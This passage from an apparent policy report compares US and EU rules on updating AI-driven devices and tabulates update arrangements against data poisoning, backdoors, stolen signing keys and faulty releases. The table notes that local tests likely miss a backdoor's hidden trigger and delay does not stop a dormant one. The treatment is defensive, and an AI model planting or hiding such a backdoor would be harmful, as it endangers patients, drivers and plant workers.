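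Under US law, a manufacturer may need new approval for each significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve an optional "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. FDA guidance for AI devices, first finalized in December 2024, recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a maker of an infusion pump might get approval to retrain its alarm model on new data, provided that the retrained model misses no more blockages than before. The manufacturer can then release a model that meets the plan without another application, but needs a new review for changes outside the plan.

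Manufacturers have less choice about security updates for medical devices. Since March 2023, applications for new "cyber devices", roughly those that contain software and can connect to the internet, have had to include a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must provide patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

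Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals most directly with learning from a fleet. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lives. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. For systems that continue to learn in service, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A self-learning fault monitor that gradually comes to treat hotter motors as normal has a related problem.

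The Act doesn't specify a filter, a maximum share of hostile devices or a test for backdoors, and existing filters handle uneven data poorly, so it is hard to say what "appropriate" will mean in practice. These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles, which the EU regulates through separate legislation.

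### Where a duty to update limits isolation

None of these laws requires every monitor to have a wireless connection. A manufacturer of industrial monitors could probably comply with the Cyber Resilience Act by publishing signed updates and notifying its customers, whose technicians would install the updates by hand. The manufacturer has to make each update available without delay, but the customer can decide how to bring it into the plant.

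Permanently fixed memory is harder to justify, because no update can repair it. The Act's product requirements depend on a risk assessment, so a manufacturer could argue that a tiny monitor without an inbound connection doesn't need to be rewritable. The manufacturer would have to document that argument, and might have to replace the chips if a serious flaw were found. Memory that a technician can rewrite after turning a physical switch is a safer choice under the law, although an attacker with access to the robot could rewrite it too.

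Removing a device's radio may not remove the duty to plan for patches. In its 2025 guidance on medical device cybersecurity, the FDA counts connectors such as USB and Ethernet ports as an ability to connect to the internet, so a pump with no Wi-Fi but a USB port for service would still need such a plan. For cars, Regulation 155 makes full isolation difficult because manufacturers must detect attacks on their vehicles, which they can hardly do without receiving data from them. Logs collected at service visits might satisfy part of this requirement, but the manufacturer would learn of an attack months late.

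The duties also restrict deliberate delay. A manufacturer can reasonably test a security repair and release it in stages over a few days, but one that withheld a finished repair for a month would struggle to claim it had acted without delay.

The table compares the arrangements, assuming that the company uses each one alone:

| Arrangement | Poisoned data or a backdoor in a release | Stolen signing key or hijacked server | Honest mistake in a release | Known flaw that needs repair | Main cost |
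|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way link out, updates by hand | No protection if technicians install the release | Stops remote delivery, but not files on a technician's laptop | Spreads slowly, so there is time to stop it | Repair is slow, though network attackers can't reach the monitor directly | A visit to every device |
| Separate keys, suppliers and schedules | A sound monitor can limit the harm | One theft changes only one component | Monitor and driving model rarely fail together | Little effect | Two teams, and compatibility work |
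| Local acceptance test with rollback | Probably misses a hidden trigger | Stops crude malware if the update can't alter the test | Catches frequent faults and restores the old version | Short delay | Storage, upkeep and some false rejections |
| Staged release | May reveal nothing | Helps only if the devices enforce the stages | Catches common faults, but few rare ones | The last group stays exposed longest | Time, and harm to the first group |
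| Deliberate delay | No protection against a dormant backdoor | Helps if somebody notices and can cancel in time | Helps only if others use or inspect the release first | Leaves every device exposed during the wait, unless repairs are exempt | Time |
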